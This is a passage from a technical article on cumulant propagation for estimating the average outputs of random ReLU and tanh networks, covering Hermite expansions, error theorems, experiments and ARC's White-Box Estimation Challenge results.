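Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked when a random network's outputs on different inputs become nearly independent. They set the weights so that the variance stays at 1 and used no biases. They then expanded the activation function in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when their input is standard normal. This turns the correlation recursion into a power series:

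$$c_{\ell+1}=p_0+p_1c_\ell+p_2c_\ell^2+\cdots,\qquad p_0=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]}.$$

Each $p_k$ is the share of $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]$ that comes from the polynomial of degree $k$, so the $p_k$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. For ReLU, the series begins $0.318+0.5c+0.159c^2$.

If $\phi$ has a nonzero mean, $p_0$ is positive and the correlation can't settle at 0. If $\phi$ is nonlinear and has mean 0, then $p_0=0$ and $p_1$ is below 1, so a correlation near 0 shrinks by roughly a factor of $p_1$ at each layer. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that in this case the correlation decays exponentially with depth for any two inputs that are not multiples of each other. Tanh has mean 0, and ReLU does too once the constant $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is subtracted from it.

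Ten layers of ordinary ReLU raise the correlation between two inputs from 0.5 to about 0.90, while ten layers of the shifted version lower it to about 0.05. In Poole and colleagues' terms, the shifted network is chaotic, since its $\chi_1$ is about 1.47.

Shifting the activation function also makes the mean output much smaller. With one hidden layer of shifted ReLU of width $n$, the average square of the mean output is about $0.23/n$, while the output variance is about 1. At width 256, estimating the mean as 0 is as accurate as averaging about 1,100 samples. For tanh without biases, the mean output is exactly 0 in every network, because negating the input negates the output.

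Dunbar and Aaronson's result relies on the expansion in powers of $1/n$ from Roberts and Yaida's book, and assumes that the terms of order $1/n^2$ stay small. The terms of order $1/n$ leave some dependence between outputs that depth does not remove. The width may have to grow exponentially with the depth to make the total dependence exponentially small in the depth. Dunbar and Aaronson propose these networks as a test case for ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns whether rare properties of random circuits always have short explanations.

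## Carrying cumulants through neural network layers, and what is proved about the error

To estimate the average output of one particular network, we have to push a summary of its inputs through its actual weights. In each layer, the linear step turns the previous layer's activations $X$ into pre-activations $Z=WX$, and the nonlinear step turns these into $\phi(Z_1),\ldots,\phi(Z_n)$. We can compute the cumulants of $Z$ exactly from those of $X$. The nonlinear step needs an approximation, which usually starts by treating the pre-activations as nearly Gaussian.

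### From means and variances to any order

Wu and colleagues trace this approach back at least to Frey and Hinton (1999), who gave formulas for the mean and variance of ReLU and several other activation functions when the input is Gaussian. If $Y$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\alpha=\mu/\sigma$, the ReLU formulas are

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Y)]=\mu\,G(\alpha)+\sigma\,g(\alpha),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Y)^2]=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,G(\alpha)+\mu\sigma\,g(\alpha),$$

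where $g$ is the standard normal density and $G(\alpha)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $\alpha$. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight probabilistic deep networks*, carried a mean and a variance for every neuron through a whole network, but ignored the covariances between neurons.

In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022), Fischer, René and colleagues explained how to carry cumulants through a network's layers, but they implemented the method and analyzed its error only up to order 2. They wanted to know which correlations in the data a network uses. In one data set, the classes differ only in their third and higher cumulants, so the means and covariances of the inputs can't distinguish them. They also trained small networks, including some that classify handwritten digits, on the cumulants of each class instead of on individual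 examples.

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived a general formula for the covariances after an activation function. They studied how uncertainty about an input affects the output, for example when someone adds Gaussian noise to an image. On nine regression data sets, their method matched an existing deterministic method to within the stated uncertainties.

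In 2026, Wu and colleagues extended the calculation to any order. They also worked out how fast the error falls as a random network gets wider, and this analysis led them to change the algorithm.

### The linear step

Cumulants are linear in each of their variables, so an order-$r$ cumulant of the pre-activations is a weighted sum of order-$r$ cumulants of the activations:

$$\kappa(Z_{i_1},\ldots,Z_{i_r})=\sum_{j_1,\ldots,j_r}W_{i_1j_1}\cdots W_{i_rj_r}\,\kappa(X_{j_1},\ldots,X_{j_r}).$$

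At order 1, a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ multiplies the vector of means by $W$. At order 2, it turns the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. If the network has biases, we add them to the means.

This step introduces no error, but it takes most of the computation. The order-$r$ cumulants form a table with $n^r$ entries. Computing all the new entries directly from the sum would take about $n^{2r}$ operations. Applying $W$ to one index at a time takes about $n^{r+1}$. For order 3 at width 256, this reduces the work from about 280 trillion operations to about 4 billion.

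The linear step also explains why a Gaussian approximation is reasonable. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of $n$ activations. If the weights are random, no small group of activations dominates the sum, so the central limit theorem suggests that the pre-activation is close to Gaussian even when the activations are not.

### Hermite expansion

The activation function enters the calculation through its Hermite coefficients. For a Gaussian $Y$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, these are

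$$h_k=\frac1{\sigma^k}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(Y)\,\mathrm{He}_k\Big(\frac{Y-\mu}\sigma\Big)\Big],$$

where the Hermite polynomials begin $1,\;x,\;x^2-1,\;x^3-3x$. When $\phi$ is smooth enough, $h_k$ is simply the average of its $k$th derivative. The coefficient $h_0$ is the average output, and $h_1$ says how much that average changes when the mean of the input moves slightly. Each neuron has its own coefficients, because each has its own mean and variance.

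The coefficients give an expansion of the activation function,

$$\phi(z)=\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{h_k\sigma^k}{k!}\,\mathrm{He}_k\Big(\frac{z-\mu}\sigma\Big).$$

If we stop at any degree, we get the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error under the Gaussian. For ReLU with a standard normal input, the coefficients are $0.399,\;0.5,\;0.399,\;0,\;-0.399,\ldots$

### The diagram formula

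We now need the cumulants of $\phi(Z_1),\ldots,\phi(Z_r)$ in terms of the cumulants of $Z_1,\ldots,Z_r$. Wu and colleagues use a formula that adds up diagrams. To make a diagram, draw $k_v$ points for each neuron $v$, and split all the points into groups. Then

$$\kappa\big(\phi(Z_1),\ldots,\phi(Z_r)\big)=\sum_{k_1,\ldots,k_r}\Big(\prod_{v=1}^r\frac{h^{(v)}_{k_v}}{k_v!}\Big)\sum_\pi\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa(Z_v:v\in S),$$

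where $h^{(v)}_k$ is a Hermite coefficient of neuron $v$ and $\pi$ runs over the allowed ways of grouping the points. A group contributes the joint cumulant of the neurons its points belong to, with a neuron repeated if several of its points are in the group.

A grouping is allowed if it links all the neurons together, as in the linked-cluster theorem for spins, and contains no group of just one or two points from the same neuron. Such a group would contribute that neuron's own mean or variance, which the Hermite coefficients already include.

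We can apply the formula to the earlier example, the average of $z^6=y^3$, where $y=z^2$ has mean 1, variance 2 and third cumulant 8. The coefficient $h_0$ is the average of $y^3$ if $y$ were Gaussian, which is 7. The only other diagram puts three points in one group. Since the third derivative of $y^3$ is 6, this diagram contributes $\tfrac{6}{3!}\cdot8=8$, giving the correct total of 15.

An ordinary power series for $\phi$ also gives a diagram formula, but we can't truncate it safely. Groups that contain only a neuron's own mean or variance don't shrink as the network gets wider, so we could keep adding them and get infinitely many diagrams of similar size. The Hermite coefficients sum all of these diagrams at once.

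### ReLU on standard normal inputs

If the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian, only groups of two points contribute, and each must join one neuron to the other. With $k$ points per neuron there are $k!$ ways to pair them, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)\big)=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{h^{(i)}_kh^{(j)}_k}{k!}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_i,Z_j)^k.$$

This is the formula of Wright and colleagues. For two standard normal pre-activations with correlation $\rho$, ReLU gives

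$$\frac\rho4+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{48\pi}+\cdots$$

The table compares the leading term, $\rho/4$, with the exact covariance.

| Pair of neurons | Correlation | Leading term | Exact covariance | Leading term too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical first-layer pair at width 256 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0159 | 2% |
| More strongly correlated pair | 0.1 | 0.0250 | 0.0258 | 3% |
| A neuron with itself | 1 | 0.250 | 0.341 | 27% |

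For two different neurons, the leading term is accurate and improves with width, because typical correlations shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. A neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so the leading term underestimates its variance by 27% at any width. Adding the next term raises the estimate to 0.330, and later terms reduce the remaining error slowly.

This error affects every later layer. In the ReLU networks considered earlier, the second layer's pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 1.17 over inputs. The leading term alone gives 1.00, so for a neuron whose pre-activation has mean 0, the estimated average activation is 0.40 instead of 0.47. Each pre-activation in the next layer sums $n$ such errors with random weights of size about $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the total doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

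### Power cumulants

Wu and colleagues fix this by rewriting any cumulant that repeats a neuron in terms of powers of that neuron's activation. With $X_i=\phi(Z_i)$ and $X_j=\phi(Z_j)$,

$$\kappa(X_i,X_i)=\mathbb{E}[X_i^2]-\mathbb{E}[X_i]^2,$$

$$\kappa(X_i,X_i,X_j)=\mathrm{Cov}(X_i^2,X_j)-2\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j).$$

They call the cumulants on the right power cumulants. No neuron appears twice in any of them, and correlations between different neurons are small, so it is safe to stop the expansion early. The function $\phi^2$ gets its own Hermite coefficients, as if it were another activation function. For ReLU with a standard normal input, $\mathbb{E}[X_i^2]=1/2$ and $\mathbb{E}[X_i]^2=1/(2\pi)$, so the exact variance is $1/2-1/(2\pi)\approx 0.341$.

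### Order 2, step by step

Covariance propagation ($K=2$) starts with means $\mu=0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma=I$, which describe the input exactly. For each layer:

1. Replace $\mu$ by $W\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by $W\Sigma W^{\top}$.
2. For each neuron, take a Gaussian $Y$ with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\Sigma_{ii}$, and compute $a_i=\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)]$, $b_i=\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)^2]$ and the first Hermite coefficient $c_i$.
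3. Set the new mean to $a_i$ and the new variance to $b_i-a_i^2$.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of different neurons by $c_ic_j$.

The last layer has no activation function, so the procedure stops after step 1 and returns $\mu$. For ReLU, $c_i$ is the probability that neuron $i$ is active, so the covariance between two neurons that are each active half the time falls to a quarter of its previous value.

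The covariance matrix in this procedure never implies a negative variance for a weighted sum of neurons. Multiplying each entry $\Sigma_{ij}$ by $c_ic_j$ preserves this property, and so does step 3, which never lowers a diagonal entry because the exact variance $b_i-a_i^2$ is at least $c_i^2\Sigma_{ii}$.

For ReLU, Frey and Hinton's formulas give $a_i$ and $b_i$ directly. For tanh, Wu and colleagues evaluate the function at 100 fixed points and take a weighted sum. They acknowledge that this is arguably a form of sampling, although each calculation involves one variable rather than all $n$ inputs.

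Kuang and Lin (2026) calculate the covariances between different neurons exactly under the Gaussian assumption, instead of keeping only the leading term. According to Wu and colleagues' analysis, this improvement shrinks faster than the remaining error as width grows, so the exact calculation should make little difference in a wide random network.

### Order 1 and the extra trace

Mean propagation ($K=1$) would be inaccurate if it tracked only the means, because the average output of a ReLU depends strongly on the variance of its input. Wu and colleagues therefore keep one extra number, the average variance $s$ of the neurons in a layer. The procedure starts with $\mu=0$ and $s=1$. For each layer:

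1. Replace $\mu$ by $W\mu$, and give neuron $i$ the variance $s\sum_jW_{ij}^2$.
2. Compute $a_i$ and $b_i$ as before, and set the new mean to $a_i$.
3. Set $s$ to the average of $b_i-a_i^2$ over the layer.

Tracking each variance separately would be more accurate, but a single average is enough for the error to fall like $1/n$, because the neurons' variances are similar in a wide random layer. The leading operation count is $4n^2$ per layer, about the same as running the network on two samples. Covariance propagation uses about $7n^3$ per layer, equivalent to about 900 samples at width 256.

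With one hidden layer, both procedures give the exact average output, because the first pre-activations are exactly Gaussian and their variances are the sums of squared weights that step 1 computes.

The number $s$ is an example of a more general correction. Wu and colleagues proved upper bounds on the average squared size of each type of pre-activation cumulant in random networks with polynomial activations:

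| Order | Every neuron appears an even number of times | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | — | $1$ |
| 2 | $1$ | $1/n$ |
| 3 | — | $1/n^2$ |
| 4 | $1/n^2$ | $1/n^3$ |
| 5 | — | $1/n^4$ |
| 6 | $1/n^4$ | $1/n^5$ |

To get a mean squared error of order $1/n^K$, we can drop the cumulants whose squares are of that order or smaller. For $K=2$, we drop all cumulants of order 3 and higher. For $K=3$, we can drop most fourth-order cumulants, but those of the form $\kappa(Z_i,Z_i,Z_j,Z_j)$ are too large. The same problem arises for every odd $K$.

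One number is again enough to summarize these cumulants. At $K=3$ it is the sum of $\kappa(X_i,X_i,X_j,X_j)$ over all $i$ and $j$, which Wu and colleagues call the full trace. Random Gaussian weights have no preferred direction, so the next layer mixes these cumulants thoroughly and mostly preserves their total. When Wu and colleagues removed both the power cumulants and the extra trace in experiments, the error no longer fell with width.

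### The factorized and augmented versions

At order 3 and above, the linear step is the bottleneck. For $K=3$ it has to transform a table of $n^3$ cumulants, which takes about $n^4$ operations. The factorized version avoids writing out the table by storing it as a sum of products,

$$T_{ijk}=\sum_{m=1}^JA_{im}B_{jm}C_{km},$$

averaged over the orders of $i$, $j$ and $k$. The linear step then only has to replace $A$, $B$ and $C$ by $WA$, $WB$ and $WC$. This takes about $n^2J$ operations, or about $n^3$ if $J$ is a fixed multiple of $n$.

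The table has this form because of how third cumulants arise. The Gaussian input has none. An activation function creates them mainly from chains of covariances, in which neurons $i$ and $k$ are both correlated with neuron $j$. Such a chain contributes

$$h_1^{(i)}\,h_2^{(j)}\,h_1^{(k)}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_i,Z_j)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_j,Z_k),$$

which we can store as a sum of $n$ products, one for each choice of the middle neuron. With the other diagrams and some corrections for repeated neurons, each layer adds $6n$ products to the list.

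Factorizing gives exactly the same estimate as the basic version and reduces the running time by a factor of $n$ for every $K\ge3$. But the list of products gets longer at each layer, so the time grows with the square of the depth. For a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers and $K=3$, the leading operation counts are $\tfrac73n^4L$ for the basic version and $30n^3L^2$ for the factorized one. By these terms alone, factorizing is faster when the width is more than about 13 times the depth.

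The augmented version tracks more information just above order $K$. It sets two of the neurons in the order-$(K+1)$ cumulants equal, sums over them, and keeps the whole resulting table rather than only the full trace. The table has order $K-1$, so for $K\ge3$ it adds nothing to the leading term of the basic version's running time. When $K$ is even, the augmented version also keeps the full trace at order $K+2$. The error still falls like $1/n^K$, but with a smaller constant.

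### The two theorems

Wu and colleagues prove their results under these assumptions:

- The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $2/n$.
- The inputs are independent standard normal variables.
- The number of hidden layers stays fixed as the width $n$ goes to infinity.
- The activation functions are fixed polynomials.
- The error tolerance $\varepsilon$ is at most 1 and shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

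Theorem 5.1 then guarantees an estimation procedure that takes the weights and $\varepsilon$, runs in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, and has a mean squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$ for each output. Theorem 5.2 adds the condition that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, and reduces the time to $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$. Monte Carlo sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, since it uses about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of $n^2$ operations each. Up to constants, the basic version therefore matches sampling in running time, and the factorized version is faster by a factor of $n$. These comparisons assume that all three methods use ordinary matrix multiplication.

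At some tolerances the advantage is larger than one would expect from the theorems. The table shows how running times grow with width when the target error is exactly $1/n^K$.

| $K$ | Mean squared error | Sampling | Basic version | Factorized version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/n$ | $n^3$ | $n^2$ | $n^2$ |
| 2 | $1/n^2$ | $n^4$ | $n^3$ | $n^3$ |
| 3 | $1/n^3$ | $n^5$ | $n^4$ | $n^3$ |
| 4 | $1/n^4$ | $n^6$ | $n^5$ | $n^4$ |

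The theorems also have to cover the tolerances in between. For an error slightly below $1/n^2$, the procedure has to move up to $K=3$. The basic version then takes time $n^4$, only slightly less than sampling. The factorized version takes time $n^3$, so it is still faster than sampling by a factor of about $n$. It has no such advantage just below $1/n$, because factorizing doesn't speed up $K=2$. This is why Theorem 5.2 needs its extra condition.

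The errors in both theorems are averages over random weights, so an individual network can have a much larger error. Neither theorem gives the width at which the method starts to beat sampling. The condition on $\varepsilon$ keeps $K$ bounded and excludes the case where the width is fixed and the target error keeps shrinking. Nobody knows whether a method that avoids sampling can do as well as sampling in that case.

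Neither theorem covers ReLU, which Wu and colleagues use in most of their experiments. They believe the results extend to general activation functions, but have only a conditional proof. They still need to show, among other things, that the error from stopping the diagram formula early is no larger than the terms left out. The formula has finitely many terms when the activation function is a polynomial, but they don't expect the infinite sum for other functions to converge at a fixed width. They hope to show that a fixed number of terms becomes accurate as the width grows, as happens with Edgeworth series. ReLU is also harder because some of its Hermite coefficients become infinite as the variance of the input approaches 0.

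### Why the error falls as $1/n^K$

In their proof, Wu and colleagues follow the cumulants through the network one layer at a time. They first bound certain sums of products of the true cumulants. The cumulants in each product share neurons, so that they form a single connected piece, and the sum runs over all the neurons. Such a sum grows no faster than $n$. For example, the sum of all the squared variances and covariances is of order $n$.

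For the input, any such sum is at most $n$, because the covariance matrix is the identity and all other cumulants are zero. In the linear step, averaging over the new Gaussian weights pairs them up, and each pair contributes a factor of $2/n$. Pairing weights can split a connected sum into pieces, each of order $n$, but each pair creates at most one extra piece, so the factors of $1/n$ cancel all the extra factors of $n$. In the activation step, the diagram formula replaces each cumulant with connected diagrams, so the sum stays connected.

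The sizes in the earlier table follow from the same counting. The square of an order-$r$ pre-activation cumulant contains 2$r$ weights, which form $r$ pairs and contribute a factor of order $1/n^r$. The remaining sum has two connected pieces if every neuron appears an even number of times, and one otherwise. The squared size is therefore at most of order $n^2/n^r$ or $n/n^r$, respectively.

The algorithm keeps enough terms that everything it drops has an average square of at most order $1/n^K$. We also have to check that later layers don't amplify the errors. If $e_j$ is the error in the estimated mean of activation $j$, the resulting error in the mean of pre-activation $i$ is

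$$\sum_{j=1}^nW_{ij}e_j.$$

The errors come from earlier layers, so they are independent of the new weights. The sum has $n$ terms, each with a mean square of about $(2/n)(1/n^K)$, so the total is about $2/n^K$. Errors in higher cumulants behave similarly, and because the number of layers is fixed, the final error is still of order $1/n^K$.

This argument requires independence. If the weights lined up with the errors, the squared error could be about $n$ times larger. This is very unlikely with random weights, but the proof does not cover weights that someone has trained or chosen.

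### Dependence on depth

The theorems treat the depth as a constant, so they don't say how the error grows as layers are added. From a rough analysis, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the variance-normalized error is at most

$$c_K\Big(\frac Ln\Big)^K,$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. If the conjectured bound describes the actual error, doubling the depth would double the error at $K=1$ and multiply it by 16 at $K=4$. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

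If depth and width grow in proportion, $L/n$ stays constant, so the conjectured bound no longer shrinks. ARC lists this as an open problem. Wu and colleagues believe a better algorithm could avoid the growth with depth, but they haven't found one.

### Expectations of random products

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applied a related method to other problems, where the goal is to estimate the average over $x$ of a product $F(c_1,x)\cdots F(c_k,x)$ and the $c_i$ are random but known. The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. Cumulant propagation also alternates between calculating and simplifying, but this method uses the distribution of the remaining factors to identify which parts of the current function are likely to affect the final average most. It keeps those parts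 and drops the rest.

One problem is finding the fraction of a sphere that lies in the intersection of $k$ random halfspaces, which is also the probability that $k$ neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are all active. Another is random #3-SAT, which is counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy $k$ random clauses of three variables each. For both, the Alignment Research Center reports that its methods roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors. These results concern the average error over random instances, so they are consistent with counting being hard in the worst case.

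Another of its methods handles products of functions on bits when each function has only a few nonzero Fourier coefficients, so that it is a weighted sum of a few products of $\pm1$ variables. The coefficients can have any size as long as their signs are random. This gives a second algorithm for #3-SAT.

The methods are even further behind sampling on the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s. When the entries are $+1$ and $-1$ instead, matching sampling is trivial because the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated.

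## Tests on random and trained networks

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on random ReLU networks to find the width at which it starts to beat sampling, which the theorems on wide networks don't give. The networks had widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and the tests used every order $K$ from 1 to 4. For each setting, they drew five sets of weights and averaged the squared error over all the outputs. They had no exact answers, so they estimated reference values by running each network on $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) random inputs. These values have a variance-normalized error of about $6\times10^{-11}$.

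They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A method that is "10 times better" than sampling has a tenth of the error with the same number of FLOPs, or the same error with a tenth of the FLOPs.

### Results at width 256

With two hidden layers, the factorized versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times better than sampling. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times better across seven orders of magnitude of compute. With eight layers, they were still better than sampling at low $K$ but worse at $K=4$.

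The conjectured error of $c_K(L/n)^K$ explains why depth hurts high orders most. At $K=4$, doubling the number of layers multiplies this error by 16 and the factorized version's running time by about 4, while a sampling run takes only twice as long. The advantage over sampling therefore shrinks by a factor of about 32, compared with a factor of 4 at $K=2$. In the experiments, the error did grow roughly like $L^K$ in the deeper networks.

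By contrast, the error falls as width grows. With four hidden layers, it closely followed $1/n^K$ once the network was wide. The algorithm did poorly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, and raising $K$ could make the estimate worse. Some of these estimates had a variance-normalized error above 10, which is more than ten times the error expected from a single run of the network.

There are better forms of sampling than Monte Carlo, so Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo, which chooses inputs that cover the space more evenly than random ones. They used scrambled Sobol sequences, a standard choice, which reduced the error by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did in the shallower networks.

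Without power cumulants and the extra trace, the error of cumulant propagation doesn't fall with width. When $K=1$, for example, the algorithm without the extra trace assumes that every pre-activation has variance 1, but in the first layer the variance is about 2. It therefore estimates the average activation there as 0.40 instead of 0.56, and adding neurons doesn't reduce this error.

Two other activation functions gave similar results. One was GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and the other was tanh with random biases.

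The algorithm compares less well with sampling on running time than on FLOPs, and the current code often does worse than sampling on running time. Nearly all of the algorithm's FLOPs are in matrix multiplications, which computers do very fast, but the few that remain take up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this.

### ARC's estimation contest

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, opened a contest to find better algorithms. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average activation of every neuron over standard normal inputs. Only the last layer's averages count toward the score. Any method is allowed, including sampling.

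The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the FLOP budget the program uses, and lower is better. AIcrowd at first treated any fraction below 0.5 as 0.5, and later lowered this minimum to 0.1. A program that only samples can't improve its score by taking more samples, because doubling the number of runs halves the mean squared error but doubles the fraction.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a network four times as deep as the one in the warm-up round. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced a wider and shallower network. In all three rounds, the budget allows about 65,000 runs of the network.

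| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

In the warm-up round, the best entries seem to have been variants of factorized third-order propagation, combined with small neural networks that took the estimated cumulants as inputs. In Phase 1, however, the best methods on the deeper network tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd.

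There are no final results yet. Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026, and when AIcrowd announced it, the Phase 1 entries were still being re-run on networks that no contestant had seen. The best available account of Phase 1 is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* by jamesrahenry (2026), a contestant who used a language model to help summarize the methods that others had published. Its scores come from the public leaderboard.

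There are reasons for some caution about those scores. AIcrowd removed the two leading entries because their errors were too low for any published method to explain. Another contestant disclosed that their high-ranking entry relied on a fault in the FLOP counter. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant pointed out an entry that used the same number of FLOPs on all 50 private test networks but a varying number on the 50 public ones, as if someone had adapted it to the public set. The published methods are also a small part of the field. An earlier edition of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, mentions a contestant who found 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

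### What worked on 32 layers

The table compares several Phase 1 entries with plain sampling. The third column gives the equivalent number of samples, calculated from the variance of one run of these networks (about 0.0405).

| Method | Mean squared error | Equivalent samples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, full budget | $6.5\times10^{-7}$ | 63,000 | $6.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Modified third-order propagation | $2.7\times10^{-6}$ | 15,000 | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ |
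| Fixed set of inputs | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ | 190,000 | $9.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| Fixed set of inputs with a cumulant correction | $1.9\times10^{-7}$ | 210,000 | $9.1\times10^{-8}$ |
| Leader, method unpublished | $3.6\times10^{-8}$ | 1,100,000 | $1.8\times10^{-8}$ |

Several of the strongest published entries ran the network on a carefully chosen set of 66,048 inputs instead of random ones. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the length of the input doubles the output, so only the average over directions is hard to estimate. The contestants took 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, arranged so that any two directions from different sets have a cosine of exactly $\pm1/16$, and used each direction together with its opposite. This spreads the inputs very evenly over the sphere.

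A contestant called kaileh57 proved that, on average over infinitely wide random networks of this depth, no other fixed set of the same size with nonnegative weights can have an error more than about 0.02% lower than such a set's. The current leader's error is about a fifth of what these sets achieve, so the leading entry probably does something else, such as choosing its inputs or their weights separately for each network.

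Team Puffi got the best score among the methods in the survey by running the network on the fixed set of inputs and also propagating cumulants through the first nine layers. The team used the difference between the two results at layer 9 to estimate the error from the chosen inputs, calculated what that error would become at the last layer, and subtracted part of it. On 50 networks, this correction lowered the mean squared error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 26.3%). Cumulants were useful here because the team stopped propagating them before the errors in the cumulants grew too large.

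The same team tried to improve cumulant propagation itself. Their method keeps third-order propagation but stores the fourth cumulants in heavily compressed form, and some of its constants were fitted to 160 example networks. On 30 new networks, its error was 77% lower than that of ordinary third-order propagation and 48% lower than that of fourth-order propagation. The method used about half the budget, whereas the factorized fourth-order method would need about 100 times the budget. It was still eight times less accurate than the fixed set of inputs.

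Based on these percentages, third-order propagation on 32 layers is about as accurate as 3,400 samples, and fourth-order propagation is about as accurate as 7,700. The fourth order is hardly worth using, since it takes 100 times the compute budget, which would be enough for over 6 million samples.

Team Puffi also measured how each method's error grows with depth $L$. The error grew like $L^{2.69}$ at order 3 and $L^{4.13}$ at order 4, close to the $L^3$ and $L^4$ that Wu and colleagues had conjectured. The error of Team Puffi's own method grew like $L^{2.21}$.

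### Where the error comes from

A contestant called trim_qewas found that, in a deep network, 95% of the error after a typical layer came from the layer before. Another, keenanpepper, gave a propagation method the exact means and covariances at every layer, so that errors could not build up. The mean squared error then fell to $8.1\times10^{-7}$, as accurate as about 50,000 samples. The Gaussian approximation is therefore quite good for any one layer, even in the middle of a deep network, and most of the error arises because each layer starts from slightly wrong means and covariances.

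Replacing only some of those numbers with their exact values can make the estimate less accurate. When trim_qewas gave a tuned second-order method the exact variance of each neuron, the method's answer became 8.5 times worse. Its constants had been compensating for errors in the variances, much as the two errors in the mean of $z^6-15z^2$ canceled earlier.

Depth also makes sampling easier, because in a random ReLU network the outputs for different inputs become more alike with every layer. After 32 layers, a neuron's squared activation still averages about 1, but its variance over inputs is only about 0.04. A few samples therefore give a small absolute error, while the error of cumulant propagation keeps accumulating.

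jamesrahenry tested at what depth the two methods are equally good, using a basic analytic estimate and giving sampling the same amount of computation. The crossover came before 24 layers at width 64, at about 32 layers at width 256, and at 48 layers or more at width 1,024. At 12 layers the analytic estimate won at every width, in agreement with Wu and colleagues. For the Phase 1 network, the ratio of the two errors was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38.

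That tie is for a budget of only about 500 runs, and the contest allowed 65,000. More runs make a sampled estimate more accurate, but the error of an analytic estimate stays fixed unless it uses a higher order, which required too much computation on this network. A mixture of the two should therefore rely less on the analytic estimate as the budget grows.

AIcrowd chose the Phase 2 network to make cumulant methods more competitive. Its depth-to-width ratio is an eighth of the Phase 1 value. If the conjectured formula holds, the variance-normalized error falls by a factor of 64 at order 2 and 512 at order 3. One Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gives 75% weight to a form of covariance propagation and 25% to Monte Carlo sampling. It scored $3.0\times10^{-7}$ on 100 public networks while using about 9% of the budget. The mixture can be more accurate than either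 method alone because their errors have different causes and partly cancel.

A separate prize rewards the idea that most improves the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) understanding of the problem. The judges prefer mechanistic methods to ones that depend on heavy sampling or finely tuned constants, according to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. The highest-scoring method may therefore not be the one ARC finds most useful.

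### Training a network on the estimate

All of these networks had random weights. ARC regards random networks as a first step, because the networks people want to understand have been trained.

In one small training test, Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with four hidden layers. Cumulant propagation is differentiable, so they could calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the estimated loss, and adjust the weights to lower it. They call this mechanistic distillation, since the student learns without either network running on an input. For comparison, they trained a second student in the usual way, on random inputs, with a similar number of FLOPs per step.

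The student trained on the estimate learned well, but slightly less efficiently than the other student. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because their algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The small width may also have contributed. Both networks have four layers, so the depth-to-width ratio is 1/4 for the teacher and 1/2 for the student, far above the values at which the algorithm beats sampling. Testing wider networks would help separate the two explanations.

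Training on an estimated loss can lower the estimate by finding weights for which it is wrong. Ordinary training doesn't have this risk because it uses a fresh batch of random inputs at every step, which leaves no fixed error to exploit.

Fischer and colleagues had trained their digit classifiers in a similar way, using the means and covariances of images from the standard MNIST collection. The classifiers' success suggests that orders 1 and 2 contain much of what a small network needs to tell digits apart. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because those are trained on the images themselves and can learn to use information that means and covariances leave out.

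### Stronger correlations between neurons

Cumulant propagation works at initialization partly because different neurons are nearly uncorrelated. Training may correlate them, for example by giving two neurons similar input weights because both respond to the same useful feature.

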